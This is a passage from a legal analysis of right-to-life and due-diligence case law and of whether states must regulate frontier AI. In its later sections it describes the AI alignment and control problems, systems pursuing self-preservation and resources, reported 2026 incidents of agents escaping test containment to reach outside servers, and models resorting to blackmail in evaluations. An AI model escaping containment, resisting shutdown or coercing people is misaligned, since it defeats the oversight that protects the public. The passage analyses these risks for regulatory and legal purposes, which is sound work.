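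On the third question, the Court accepted that the link between one state's failings and the harm to a particular person is weaker than in a case about local pollution. But it refused to require proof that the harm would not have occurred if the state had acted properly. Under paragraph 444, it is enough that the authorities failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The Court had already used this test in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), about sexual abuse in an Irish school. It had also taken a similar view of the blocked river in Vladivostok, which had made the flood worse but was not its only cause.

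The test is more lenient than the Court's reasoning in *Osman*, but it still requires some causal link. A measure that could not have made any difference would not satisfy it, and the risk must reach a certain threshold before the state has a duty to act.

To answer the fourth question, the Court relied on the UN climate treaties, which give each country responsibilities according to its capabilities. A state has to do its own share and can't avoid responsibility by pointing to others' failures. When several states contribute to one injury in other areas of international law, judges likewise assess each state's conduct separately against its own obligations.

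Together these answers are convincing, but they are less consistent with each other than the Court implied. It did not estimate how much Swiss emission cuts would have reduced the heat in Geneva, and the effect would presumably have been too small to notice. The "real prospect" of mitigating the harm therefore depends mainly on the assumption that other countries also cut their emissions. The better justification is that if every country could use the smallness of its contribution as a defence, none would be responsible for a harm they had all caused.

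That argument works well for climate change because each additional tonne of emissions makes the problem slightly worse. It needs some adjustment if one source could cause an entire disaster by itself. A state might then regulate every company on its territory perfectly and still suffer a catastrophe that began abroad. But its regulation would have removed some possible sources, and a state that is home to many of them could reduce risk far more this way than Switzerland can by cutting its emissions.

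### People in other countries

On the day of the Swiss judgment, the same Grand Chamber rejected the idea that someone harmed by a foreign country's emissions can bring a complaint against that country, even if each state must do its share. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Duarte Agostinho and Others against Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people living in Portugal argued that emissions from 33 European states contributed to heatwaves that affected their living conditions and health.

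The applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction because they lived there. Their claims against the other 32 states required an exception to the rule that jurisdiction is mainly territorial. None of those states controlled any part of Portugal or had agents exercising power over the applicants. The applicants therefore proposed a new exception, under which a state would have jurisdiction over people abroad if it controlled the activities that harmed their rights.

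The Court accepted much of the reasoning behind this proposal. It recognised that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce greenhouse gases, and that these activities affect people in other countries. But it held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over someone merely because its decisions affect that person's interests. Almost anyone in the world could meet that test, and states could not predict to whom they owed duties under the Convention. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Court declared the complaint inadmissible against every state except Portugal for lack of jurisdiction. The complaint against Portugal then failed because the applicants had not first used the remedies available there.

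The Court was right that the exception would have been extremely broad, but the result fits awkwardly with its reasoning in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. There it gave climate protection more weight partly because emissions have worldwide effects, yet a state answers under the Convention only to people within its jurisdiction. A resident of Geneva can benefit from the duty to cut Swiss emissions, but a resident of Bangladesh, who may be in much greater danger from them, cannot bring a complaint. People abroad gain some protection indirectly, since a cut in emissions helps everyone, but they depend on someone in Switzerland to go to court.

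The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had adopted a broader approach in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 of November 2017, which Colombia had requested. Under this opinion, people outside a state's territory come within its jurisdiction if an activity originating in that territory causes a violation of their rights, because the state has effective control over the activity and can prevent the harm. Paragraph 63 of General Comment 36 comes close to the same approach.

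The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the Inter-American test to climate change in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children from various countries, including Greta Thunberg, had complained about the emissions of five states. The committee accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad if its emissions harm them in a reasonably foreseeable way, but it declared the complaints inadmissible because the children had not gone to the national courts first. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights noted both the Inter-American test and *Sacchi* but declined to follow them because they rested on a different idea of jurisdiction.

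Control over the source of the harm is the better test in principle. A government can license, inspect or close a factory near its border, while the government of the people living on the other side cannot. The objection that jurisdiction would become limitless is weaker for a single dangerous installation than for greenhouse gases, which nearly everyone emits. A court could also require that the harm be serious, foreseeable and traceable to an activity the state could have regulated. The Strasbourg Court did not consider whether such conditions might make the test workable. For now, people outside a state's territory are unlikely to be able to complain to the Court about that state's failure to regulate a company.

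### Threats ten to fifteen years away

The UN Human Rights Committee did rule on the right to life in its climate cases, but found no violation of it. In October 2019 it decided *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, a case brought by Ioane Teitiota, a man from the low-lying Pacific island state of Kiribati. New Zealand had refused him asylum and sent him home in 2015. He said that the sea was spoiling wells and crops on his atoll, that scarce land had led to violent disputes, and that the islands would be uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years.

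The Committee accepted that rising seas were likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable. It also accepted that climate change could one day make it unlawful to return people to a country, and that life there might become incompatible with human dignity before the land was submerged. But it thought Kiribati still had time, over the next ten to fifteen years, to protect or relocate its people with help from other countries. It considered the danger of violence too general, and did not think the rationed water supply threatened Teitiota's life. New Zealand's tribunals had examined these facts carefully, and the Committee would have departed from their conclusions only if they had been clearly arbitrary or mistaken.

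Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin thought New Zealand should have had to show that the family would have safe drinking water, and that a government plan to provide it was not enough to show this. Duncan Laki Muhumuza pointed out that one of Teitiota's children had already suffered from blood poisoning, and argued that the Committee should not wait for deaths to become common. He compared the deportation to forcing a drowning man back onto a sinking ship on the grounds that it still had other passengers.

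In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), eight residents of four small islands in the Torres Strait brought a complaint against their own government for themselves and six children. Floods and erosion had damaged their homes, gardens and family graves, and salt water had ruined soil they used to grow food. They argued that Australia had done too little both to reduce its emissions and to defend the islands. The Committee held that Australia had violated their rights to private life, family and home, and their right to maintain their culture as an indigenous minority, because it had delayed building adequate sea defences.

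The Committee rejected the islanders' complaint about the right to life. It did not think they had shown that their health was suffering, or that they faced a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship. They had predicted that the islands would be uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, and the Committee again replied that this left the state time to protect or, if necessary, move them. Australia was by then building sea walls. Muhumuza dissented again. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Sancin also thought there had been a violation, and objected that the majority had applied a strict test from a deportation case to a state's duty to protect its own residents.

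Their objection is persuasive. In *Teitiota* the question was whether New Zealand could send a man back to a country whose own government might still protect him, whereas the government accused of acting too slowly in *Billy* was the one that had time to act. That time helps protect people only if the state uses it, and sea defences can take many years to plan and build. The Committee's approach also comes close to restoring the imminence requirement that General Comment 36 left out, even though the Committee had accepted in *Teitiota* that the loss of Kiribati was likely.

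The majority's position is easier to defend if read as a finding about Australia's conduct. A state with a credible programme under way may be doing what the duty to protect life requires, even if the danger is real. On that reading, though, the Committee should have examined whether the sea walls would be adequate and finished in time. It did find that Australia had been too slow, but it applied that finding only to the other two rights.

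Both the Committee and the Strasbourg Court therefore ruled against a government's climate policy without finding a violation of the right to life, relying instead on the protection of private life and the home. A lawyer with a similar case would be wise to plead private life as well, since it covers serious harm to health or well-being that does not yet threaten life. But this protection is weaker, as Heri points out, and it fits some dangers better than others. Rising seas damage houses long before they kill anyone, but some disasters would kill people without first causing lesser harm.

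### Due diligence in the 2025 advisory opinions

In July 2025 two international courts published non-binding advisory opinions on climate change. The International Court of Justice issued its opinion on 23 July at the UN General Assembly's request. It held unanimously that customary international law requires every state to use the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. The standard is due diligence, which the judges described as stringent because the threat is serious. What a state must do depends on its capabilities, the available science and the relevant international rules, and it must take precautions where the science is uncertain.

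Under the opinion, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company emits, but it may breach its own duty if it fails to adopt the laws needed to limit those emissions. Granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or paying subsidies may also be part of a breach. The cases about Paraguay and Côte d'Ivoire were decided on the same distinction between a company's conduct and the state's failure to regulate it, but this opinion comes from a court whose jurisdiction is open to all members of the United Nations.

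The International Court of Justice accepted that climate change may impair the right to life, and that states must protect the climate to guarantee people's rights. It agreed with the Committee that a state must not return someone to a place where climate change creates a real risk of irreparable harm to life. But it did not decide when a human rights treaty protects people outside a state's territory, because that depends on the treaty's wording. The general duty to prevent climate harm avoids this question because states owe it to one another, whether or not they have jurisdiction over the people affected. For the same reason, an individual cannot enforce it at the Court.

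On causation, the judges separated the question of whether a state has breached its duty from the question of what reparation it owes. A state that wants compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses, which will be difficult but not impossible where many countries contributed. An applicant who only wants a government to start regulating properly has less to prove. A government could therefore be in breach long before anyone could calculate its share of the damage.

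The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published its Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on 3 July, in response to questions from Chile and Colombia. It requires states to exercise "enhanced" due diligence because the danger to people's lives and other rights is so grave. They must identify and assess the risks in detail, take ambitious preventive measures to avoid the worst outcomes, use the best available science and keep the results under review. They must also regulate and supervise companies, give people access to information and the courts, and cooperate with one another.

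Much of this resembles the Strasbourg framework, but the emphasis on avoiding the worst outcomes goes further. A government could meet a target based on average forecasts and still neglect a small chance of far worse warming. The Inter-American opinion gives it a reason to plan for that possibility too. However, the opinion rests partly on a right to a healthy environment, from which the judges derived a right to a healthy climate, and neither the Convention nor the Covenant expressly contains such a right. The argument that graver dangers call for greater diligence is easier to apply under those treaties, since the right to life alone can support it and *Öneryıldız* already required regulation to match the level of risk.

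## Whether catastrophic AI risk is real, near and known enough

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could kill people on a very large scale, and about how likely that is, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and largely agree on what it does. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, nevertheless argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life already give states a legal duty to guard against the worst outcome. They had little earlier work to build on. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, found no in-depth research on AI and the right to life, and the articles she was introducing cover autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space missions and supply chains, but not human extinction.

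### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so states may not put off action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.
2. The principle reaches beyond the environment and covers dangerous technologies.
3. It forms part of the duty to protect life under human rights treaties.
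4. AI might cause human extinction, so states must regulate its development even though nobody can establish the probability.

For the last step, they explain in two parts how AI could cause extinction. The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people want, and the control problem is the difficulty of correcting or switching off a system more intelligent than its makers. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they reason that a system could achieve almost any goal more reliably if it stayed switched on, kept that goal unchanged and acquired more resources. A powerful system with a badly specified goal might therefore kill people without any hostile purpose. The catastrophe they fear requires both failures at once, because people could still correct a system with bad goals if they had kept control of it, and a system beyond human control might do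 no harm if its goals were good.

They concede that most experts who give this warning do not say extinction is likely. They also class the risk among dangers whose existence scientists dispute, which makes their legal case harder to make.

### Precaution outside environmental law

World Trade Organization (WTO) bodies have twice declined to endorse the first premise. In a 1998 case about a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body remarked that the precautionary principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". It held that the principle could not by itself override the ordinary reading of a trade treaty. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted that lawyers were still debating the principle's status and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary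 law. Druzin and colleagues quote both rulings in footnotes but do not answer them.

The law has since become more precautionary. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. It held that a state's duty of due diligence applies even where the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The full tribunal advised in 2024 that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and the International Court of Justice took a similar view in its 2025 climate opinion. However, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof when it decided a dispute over pulp mills in 2010. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but they admit that this version of precaution lacks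 enough international support.

All of these later rulings concern the environment, so they do little to support the second premise. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle's reach "is restricted to the environment". Yet he takes a demanding view of precaution within environmental law, where he believes states must act whenever there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious harm.

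Druzin and colleagues reply that environmental law was meant to protect human beings too, and that precaution has since spread to food, chemicals and public health. This is partly persuasive, but most of the practice they cite allows states to take precautions without requiring them to. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, for example, a government "may" adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. The clearest exception is European Union law. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about potential health risks from a relatively new product. That ruling supports the kind of duty they want for AI, but it applies only within the EU.

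A rule that permits states to regulate is still useful. If a trading partner objected to a government's restrictions on AI models, the government could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But a state does not breach such a rule by choosing not to regulate.

### Precaution and the right to life

The third premise has some support, but less than Druzin and colleagues claim. In *Öneryıldız*, 39 people had already died at a rubbish tip, and in *Kolyadenko*, the river below a reservoir had already flooded the applicants' homes, yet they cite both as cases about threats to life that had yet to materialise. They also cite *Billy v. Australia* to show that the UN Human Rights Committee considers dangers ten to fifteen years away, but do not mention that the islanders who brought the case lost their right-to-life claim. The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and paragraph 62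 of General Comment 36 do connect precaution with the right to life, though only for environmental harm.

Stoyanova raises a more basic objection, that duties under the Convention follow the logic of prevention rather than precaution, because they depend on what the state knew or should have known from the available evidence. She was writing in 2020, and the European Court of Human Rights has since taken "a precautionary approach" to the right to life in the Naples case. But the court applied it only to uncertainty about the effects of known poisons, not to a danger whose existence is disputed.

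A safer argument for part of the same conclusion drops the general principle and relies on the duty to assess risks. The authorities at Vladivostok had to assess all the potential risks of the reservoir, and Italy had to investigate credible concerns about the waste before the science was settled. A government that had received credible warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and had no means of testing those warnings would struggle to defend itself under these cases. It would first have to investigate, and would have to restrict the technology only if the results justified it. This is less than Druzin and colleagues claim, but judges are much more likely to accept it.

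The main economic objection, made by the American law professor John McGinnis, is that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative, so governments should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, provided that governments choose the cheapest effective means. Human rights law can accommodate some of McGinnis's concern, because it does not require disproportionate measures and because AI that improves medicine would save lives. But regulators' lack of knowledge is a poor reason not to test AI models, because testing would help them learn more.

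### A case against the United States

One can also argue, without relying on precaution, that the United States is already in breach of Article 6 of the Covenant. The White House's 2023 update to its AI research strategy listed among long-term risks the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Officials also knew that companies such as OpenAI were openly trying to build it. On this view, the threat to life was reasonably foreseeable, and the government could have taken the ordinary steps listed in *Öneryıldız*, such as licensing and supervision.

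Using the government's own words is a good tactic, but officials' mention of a possibility does not establish that they should reasonably have foreseen a threat. The passage in the strategy gave no probability or date, and "existential" does not always mean fatal. It is better evidence that the government had reason to investigate than that it already had to license AI companies. Test results or a serious incident would give a firmer date for the start of the duty than the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Artificial general intelligence began to seem possible to many ordinary people then, but a change in public impressions is weak evidence of danger.

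Another, less troubling objection is that such a duty would have no limit, because any government could prevent more deaths than it does. General Comment 36 requires only reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden, so a state that assessed the risk and acted sensibly on the results would have complied even if people later died.

### Frontier AI as a dangerous activity

Under *Öneryıldız*, Article 2 of the Convention can apply to any activity that may put life at stake, so a complainant need not show that AI is dangerous by nature. Showing this would still help, because dangerous activities need special rules. Stoyanova adds that judges expect a state to monitor such activities continuously, which makes it harder for the state to plead ignorance. Her example is *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), about a child who drowned in a water-filled pit on a building site. Turkey said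 that it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only recently begun. The Court replied that the authorities could be assumed to know about the site because they had issued a building permit.

Most uses of AI are harmless, and a complainant who described the whole technology as a dangerous activity would probably lose. They would do better to single out the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or the use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. California's legislature took a similar approach in a 2024 bill on the most powerful models. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the dangers "speculative fiction", and the governor vetoed the bill.

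The residents of Milford Haven could prove danger more easily because British law already treated gas terminals as hazardous. Where a government has not classified AI as hazardous, the complainant has to prove the danger by other means. Such a case could still succeed, since the Court grouped climate policy with its cases on dangerous activities.

### Whether the danger is genuine

Surveys of researchers are the most commonly cited evidence, and they are easy to misread. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher, but they seem to have confused two surveys. In the other one, by the research group AI Impacts, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome,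 and the median answer was 5%. Even when reported correctly, these figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are poor evidence of the size of the danger, though good evidence that many specialists take it seriously.

Governments' own advisers have also told them that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The first International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote with the backing of about thirty countries and published in January 2025, found that some experts considered this implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. One specific reason for doubt is that it may get harder and harder for AI systems to improve themselves, which would slow and then stop the rapid growth in intelligence that some researchers fear.

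This disagreement is much broader than the one about the Large Hadron Collider, where most physicists rejected the warning and the complainant could not explain how the disaster would happen. Researchers have published detailed accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and many leading figures in the field find them plausible. These accounts would probably satisfy the German judges' demand for a coherent explanation. But a coherent explanation can be wrong, so the danger may still not be "sufficiently ascertainable" under the Convention.

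Events in 2026 strengthened the evidence for parts of the explanation. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had escaped an environment meant to contain them and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one, and that other AI developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have reported similar incidents during testing.

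These incidents matter because they support one part of the theory, that AI systems may get around the limits their developers set. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) adds that evaluations from more than one laboratory have found models resorting to something like blackmail, and that the case for limits on AI, which used to depend on extrapolation, now depends partly on incident reports. That description is fair, but the word "partly" is necessary. The reports establish that developers can lose control of agents for a time, but not that a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, still less that it would kill everyone.

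### How close the danger has to be

Stoyanova found that the Court required a "real and immediate" risk only for the operational duty, under which officials must respond to a particular danger. The Court had not specified how serious or how close the risk must be for the framework duty. On that reading, someone complaining that a state had no proper AI laws would not need to show that a disaster was imminent. But in the more recent Swiss climate and Naples judgments, the Court treated a real and imminent risk as a condition for Article 2 to apply to such activities at all, so a complainant should expect to have to show one.

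The immediacy requirement is flexible. In *Öneryıldız*, the risk counted as immediate even though the explosion was almost two years away. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), about a psychiatric patient who killed himself, the judges looked for warning signs in the days before his death and found none. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque proposed that a "present" risk should be enough where the failure is systemic, which would suit AI well. His opinion was a dissent, however, and Stoyanova doubts that the change is necessary, since the framework duty already covers systemic failures.

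For AI systems already in use, a complainant could follow the reasoning in the Naples case, where present exposure was enough. People are already exposed to any crimes that publicly available models can help someone commit. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike toxic smoke, harms nobody until someone misuses it or it malfunctions. Still, the conditions for harm are present, as they were at the rubbish tip.

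Extinction is different because it would probably require systems much more capable than today's. The official analysis of the Californian bill said it aimed to reduce harm from models "not yet known to exist", and nobody is exposed to a model that does not exist. Druzin and colleagues argue that once AI reached a certain level it might improve itself within months or even minutes, in which case a state that waited until the danger was imminent would have no time to pass a law. This is a good answer in principle, and the Swiss climate judgment gives it some support, since the Court said that judges should apply the test in light of the danger that harm will become irreversible. But with climate change, warming was already under way and no government disputed the science.

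Under the Covenant, the threat need only be reasonably foreseeable. The Committee's climate decisions suggest that it may give a government time to deal with a distant threat, and a state could ask for the same over AI. That request would be less convincing than it was for rising seas, because scientists can track sea levels from year to year, but nobody can tell a government how many years it has before a much more dangerous AI system appears.

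### What governments knew

A state has no mind, so judges infer what it knew from its laws, its reports and the letters its officials received. Stoyanova identifies three possible meanings of the phrase "ought to have known". It could refer to what science had established at the time, to what officials would have learned if they had done their job, or to the information actually in front of them. The Court has not distinguished clearly between these meanings. The last is the easiest for a government to satisfy, but on AI even that meaning leaves governments little room to claim that nobody warned them:

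- In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was repeating a statement that AI scientists and company heads had signed that spring. Druzin was also a signatory.
- In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.
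- In January 2024 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged world leaders to manage the "existential threat" from uncontrolled AI development.
- In July 2026 a UN scientific panel reported that AI's capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern them, according to The Next Web. After the attack on Hugging Face that month, fifteen American state attorneys general demanded the preservation of evidence.
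- On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk (2026), in *HRC63*, a speech to the UN Human Rights Council, said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Türk is the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

The Bletchley Declaration is the most useful of these to a complainant because governments adopted it themselves and named the areas that worried them. Türk's warning carries moral authority but is weaker evidence. He said he shared the concerns of industry insiders, and he did not accuse any state of violating the right to life. According to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), the risks his office described included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, much of which would not be lethal.

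The dates matter because judges do not assess officials with hindsight. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), a case about North Sea divers, the Court considered only what Norway knew when they were working. A government could therefore say that it had little warning of mass-casualty misuse in 2020, but it could hardly say that it had none after November 2023. By August 2026 it had also heard from OpenAI that agents had escaped from a controlled environment. A state remains responsible for acting on what its officials learned under an earlier government, so the United States still has this responsibility even though President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

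A government could still object that hearing a warning is not the same as knowing of a danger. Stoyanova writes that when science is inconclusive, there may be no objective standard for judging what a state should have known, and it is less reasonable to expect protection against a vague risk of uncertain origin. The best reply is that a state should be judged by what its officials would have learned if they had done their job. She warns that if judges ignored this, a state could use its own failure to investigate as an excuse. The Naples judgment has since adopted much the same reasoning.

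That reply has a practical weakness, because companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models. In *Öneryıldız*, the Court was lenient about proof on the assumption that the authorities knew more than the victims, but a state that regulates a private laboratory may know little more than the complainant. Still, the state, unlike a resident, can pass a law requiring the laboratory to share its test results, so if it never asked for them, it would have a weak excuse for not knowing.

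### Three different dangers

Discussions of catastrophic AI risk often group together dangers that raise different legal questions. In one scenario, a terrorist uses a model's advice to spread a lethal virus. In another, an AI agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and thirty patients die. In a third, people permanently lose control of a far more capable system, and nobody survives. The following assessment is based on evidence up to October 2026.

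| | Lethal misuse | Limited lethal accident | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activity | Arguable; strongest for models that can help make weapons | Arguable; strongest for agents that can reach critical systems | Arguable, but may depend on systems nobody has built |
| Genuine and ascertainable | Arguable; a virus can plainly kill, but how much a model would help is uncertain | Probably met; agents have already breached real systems | Arguable at best; experts dispute whether the danger exists |
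| Real and imminent (Convention) | Arguable; capable models are already in use | Arguable; agents are already in use | Missing on present evidence |
| Reasonably foreseeable (Covenant) | Probably met | Probably met | Arguable |
| Known to governments | Met by November 2023 | Met by August 2026 | Governments knew of the warnings, but the danger is unproven |

On misuse, the closest precedent may be *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). In 2008 a student shot ten people dead at a college in Kauhajoki. The police had interviewed him the day before about videos he had posted online, but had let him keep his licensed pistol. The European Court of Human Rights did not think the police should have known of a real and immediate threat to the victims. It still found a violation of the right to life, because the danger of firearms gave the authorities a special duty of diligence, and they could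 easily have taken the gun away as a precaution. If a court regarded a model that can help make biological weapons as similarly dangerous, it might not require the government to have known of a planned attack.

A government could fairly reply that a pistol is made to shoot, whereas the same model might help a thousand researchers for every terrorist, and that information about viruses is also available elsewhere. The complainant would need evidence that the model gave real help beyond what a library or search engine offers. Tests can partly show whether it did, so a government that had tested the model would have a much better defence than one that merely asserted it was harmless.

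The accident is the easiest of the three to fit within existing law. It resembles the child's death at a building site in *Cevrioğlu*, where the Court accepted that a private person was primarily responsible but treated the state's failure to enforce inspections as "a relevant factor". Because the July attack reached a software platform rather than a hospital, a government could argue that nothing had yet suggested a threat to life. That defence would be weak if the agents could have reached a hospital just as easily. Identifying exposed critical systems would also be a small burden compared with decontaminating the land around Naples.

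Extinction risk is the weakest basis for a complaint under the Convention, even though extinction would be by far the worst outcome. Judges hearing a complaint based on it alone would have to settle a scientific dispute and treat a system that may not exist as an imminent danger. But many of the same precautions apply to misuse, accidents and extinction. Testing models before release and keeping agents inside secure environments would reduce the chance of a terrorist attack, a hospital accident and a permanent loss of control. A complainant could therefore base the duty to regulate on misuse or accidents, where the evidence is better, and mention extinction only as a reason for stricter rules, since regulation has to match the level of risk.

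## What regulation the duty would require of AI, and what exists

If a court accepted that the duty to protect life covers lethal misuse of frontier AI or lethal accidents with it, the court would have to decide what rules the government should have made. The obvious standard is paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız*, the rubbish tip case, which lists what rules on a dangerous activity must cover. The European Court of Human Rights wrote that list with industrial sites in mind. A state can choose its own means, so it could satisfy the list through several laws, but a government with nothing in place on one of the listed points would need a good explanation.

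### What the list would mean for AI

The list begins with licensing and setting up. A government could require a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model, which takes thousands of specialised chips and often months, or before it releases one. Permission before release would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would come too late for an accident inside the company, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers during a test. Permission matters most before a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy them and no regulator can recall them. A court probably would not insist on a formal licence, since a government could achieve much the same thing if it received notice of every new frontier model and could block any it had good reason to fear.

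A rubbish tip can mostly be secured with a fence, but an AI company has to stop thieves from copying its models' weights and stop its own agents from getting out of the computers where it tests them. Both matter to the right to life, because a thief can remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping with weapons, and an escaped agent might reach a hospital's network.

Paragraph 90 also requires that the rules "make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures". A government that relies on companies' promises would find this the hardest requirement to meet. The most obvious practical measure is to test models for dangerous capabilities and then apply safeguards that match the results. Companies may run the same tests because they promised to, and a court would give some weight to tests they had carried out, but a company can abandon its promise when a competitor releases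 a better model.

Supervision requires someone who understands the technology and has the power to stop it. In Istanbul, the Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the city council to follow the waste regulations, but the council left the tip as it was. A public institute that can only advise AI companies is in much the same position.

The public's right to information needs some adjustment for AI, because people can't escape the risk by moving house, as a family in Ümraniye could have done if warned. Information would still let hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences, and let voters judge whether their government is doing enough. Companies would have to publish which dangerous tasks a model had completed in tests, what safeguards they had applied and what had gone wrong, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon.

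Finally, the rules must include procedures for finding faults in the process and mistakes by the people responsible. For AI, companies would have to report incidents to a regulator, and employees would need protection if they reported their employer. The reports should cover near misses, because a rule that required reports only after a death would have given no warning at Ümraniye, where methane had been building up for years before it killed anyone.

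### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 comes closest to meeting these requirements. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 55, it must also test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

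Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't need permission to train or release a model, but the duty to notify and the power to order a withdrawal give the Commission some of the control it would have under a licensing system.

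Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists weapons of mass destruction and problems of control among the systemic risks. The Commission's code of practice of July 2025 requires companies that sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control. Druzin and colleagues, whose article appeared before the code, are therefore only partly right to object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction or the possibility that a system might escape human control. In any case, a statute need not mention extinction, because many of the same precautions apply to smaller disasters.

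The Act has a more serious gap in its coverage of work inside companies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Act may not cover an experiment on a model that its maker never sells. If the company later sells the model, the duties arguably extend back over the model's whole life, but an accident might happen before the sale. The Act also defines a serious incident largely by harm that has already occurred. And it gives the public less information than it gives the Commission. For example, companies must publish a summary of their training data, which is more useful to copyright owners than to people worried about safety.

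The Act's value as a defence will depend on whether the Commission uses its powers. Turkey also had detailed waste regulations, and lost its case largely because officials had not applied them. According to the Council of Europe's *The human line*, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, has called Europe's AI framework "robust" but regards implementation as the immediate challenge.

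### Britain's warnings and powers

British law contains no equivalent of Article 55. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a press release for the report of 14 September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot demand access to them, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* points out. At least thirteen regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Having so many regulators can work if somebody coordinates them, as happened at Milford Haven but not at Vladivostok.

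The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a new AI Act and a single oversight body that could test systems, investigate companies, keep a public record of incidents and order products off the market. High-risk systems would need advance approval, and developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that may be able to evade human control. These proposals would cover nearly everything in paragraph 90.

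However, the report is mainly about equality, privacy and access to a remedy, not the right to life. A complainant could use it as evidence that Parliament's human rights committee thinks the law inadequate, but it is much weaker evidence that the inadequacy violates Article 2 of the Convention.

*AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) gives 14 November as the deadline for the government's reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. In March a minister had written, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Digital Technology* (2026), that the United Kingdom already complied with its human rights obligations. Ministers had earlier promised an AI bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament in 2025, a witness said the bill's scope, which the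 government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's", was far too narrow. That criticism is fair for most human rights purposes, but a bill aimed at future models is roughly what is needed to address catastrophic risk.

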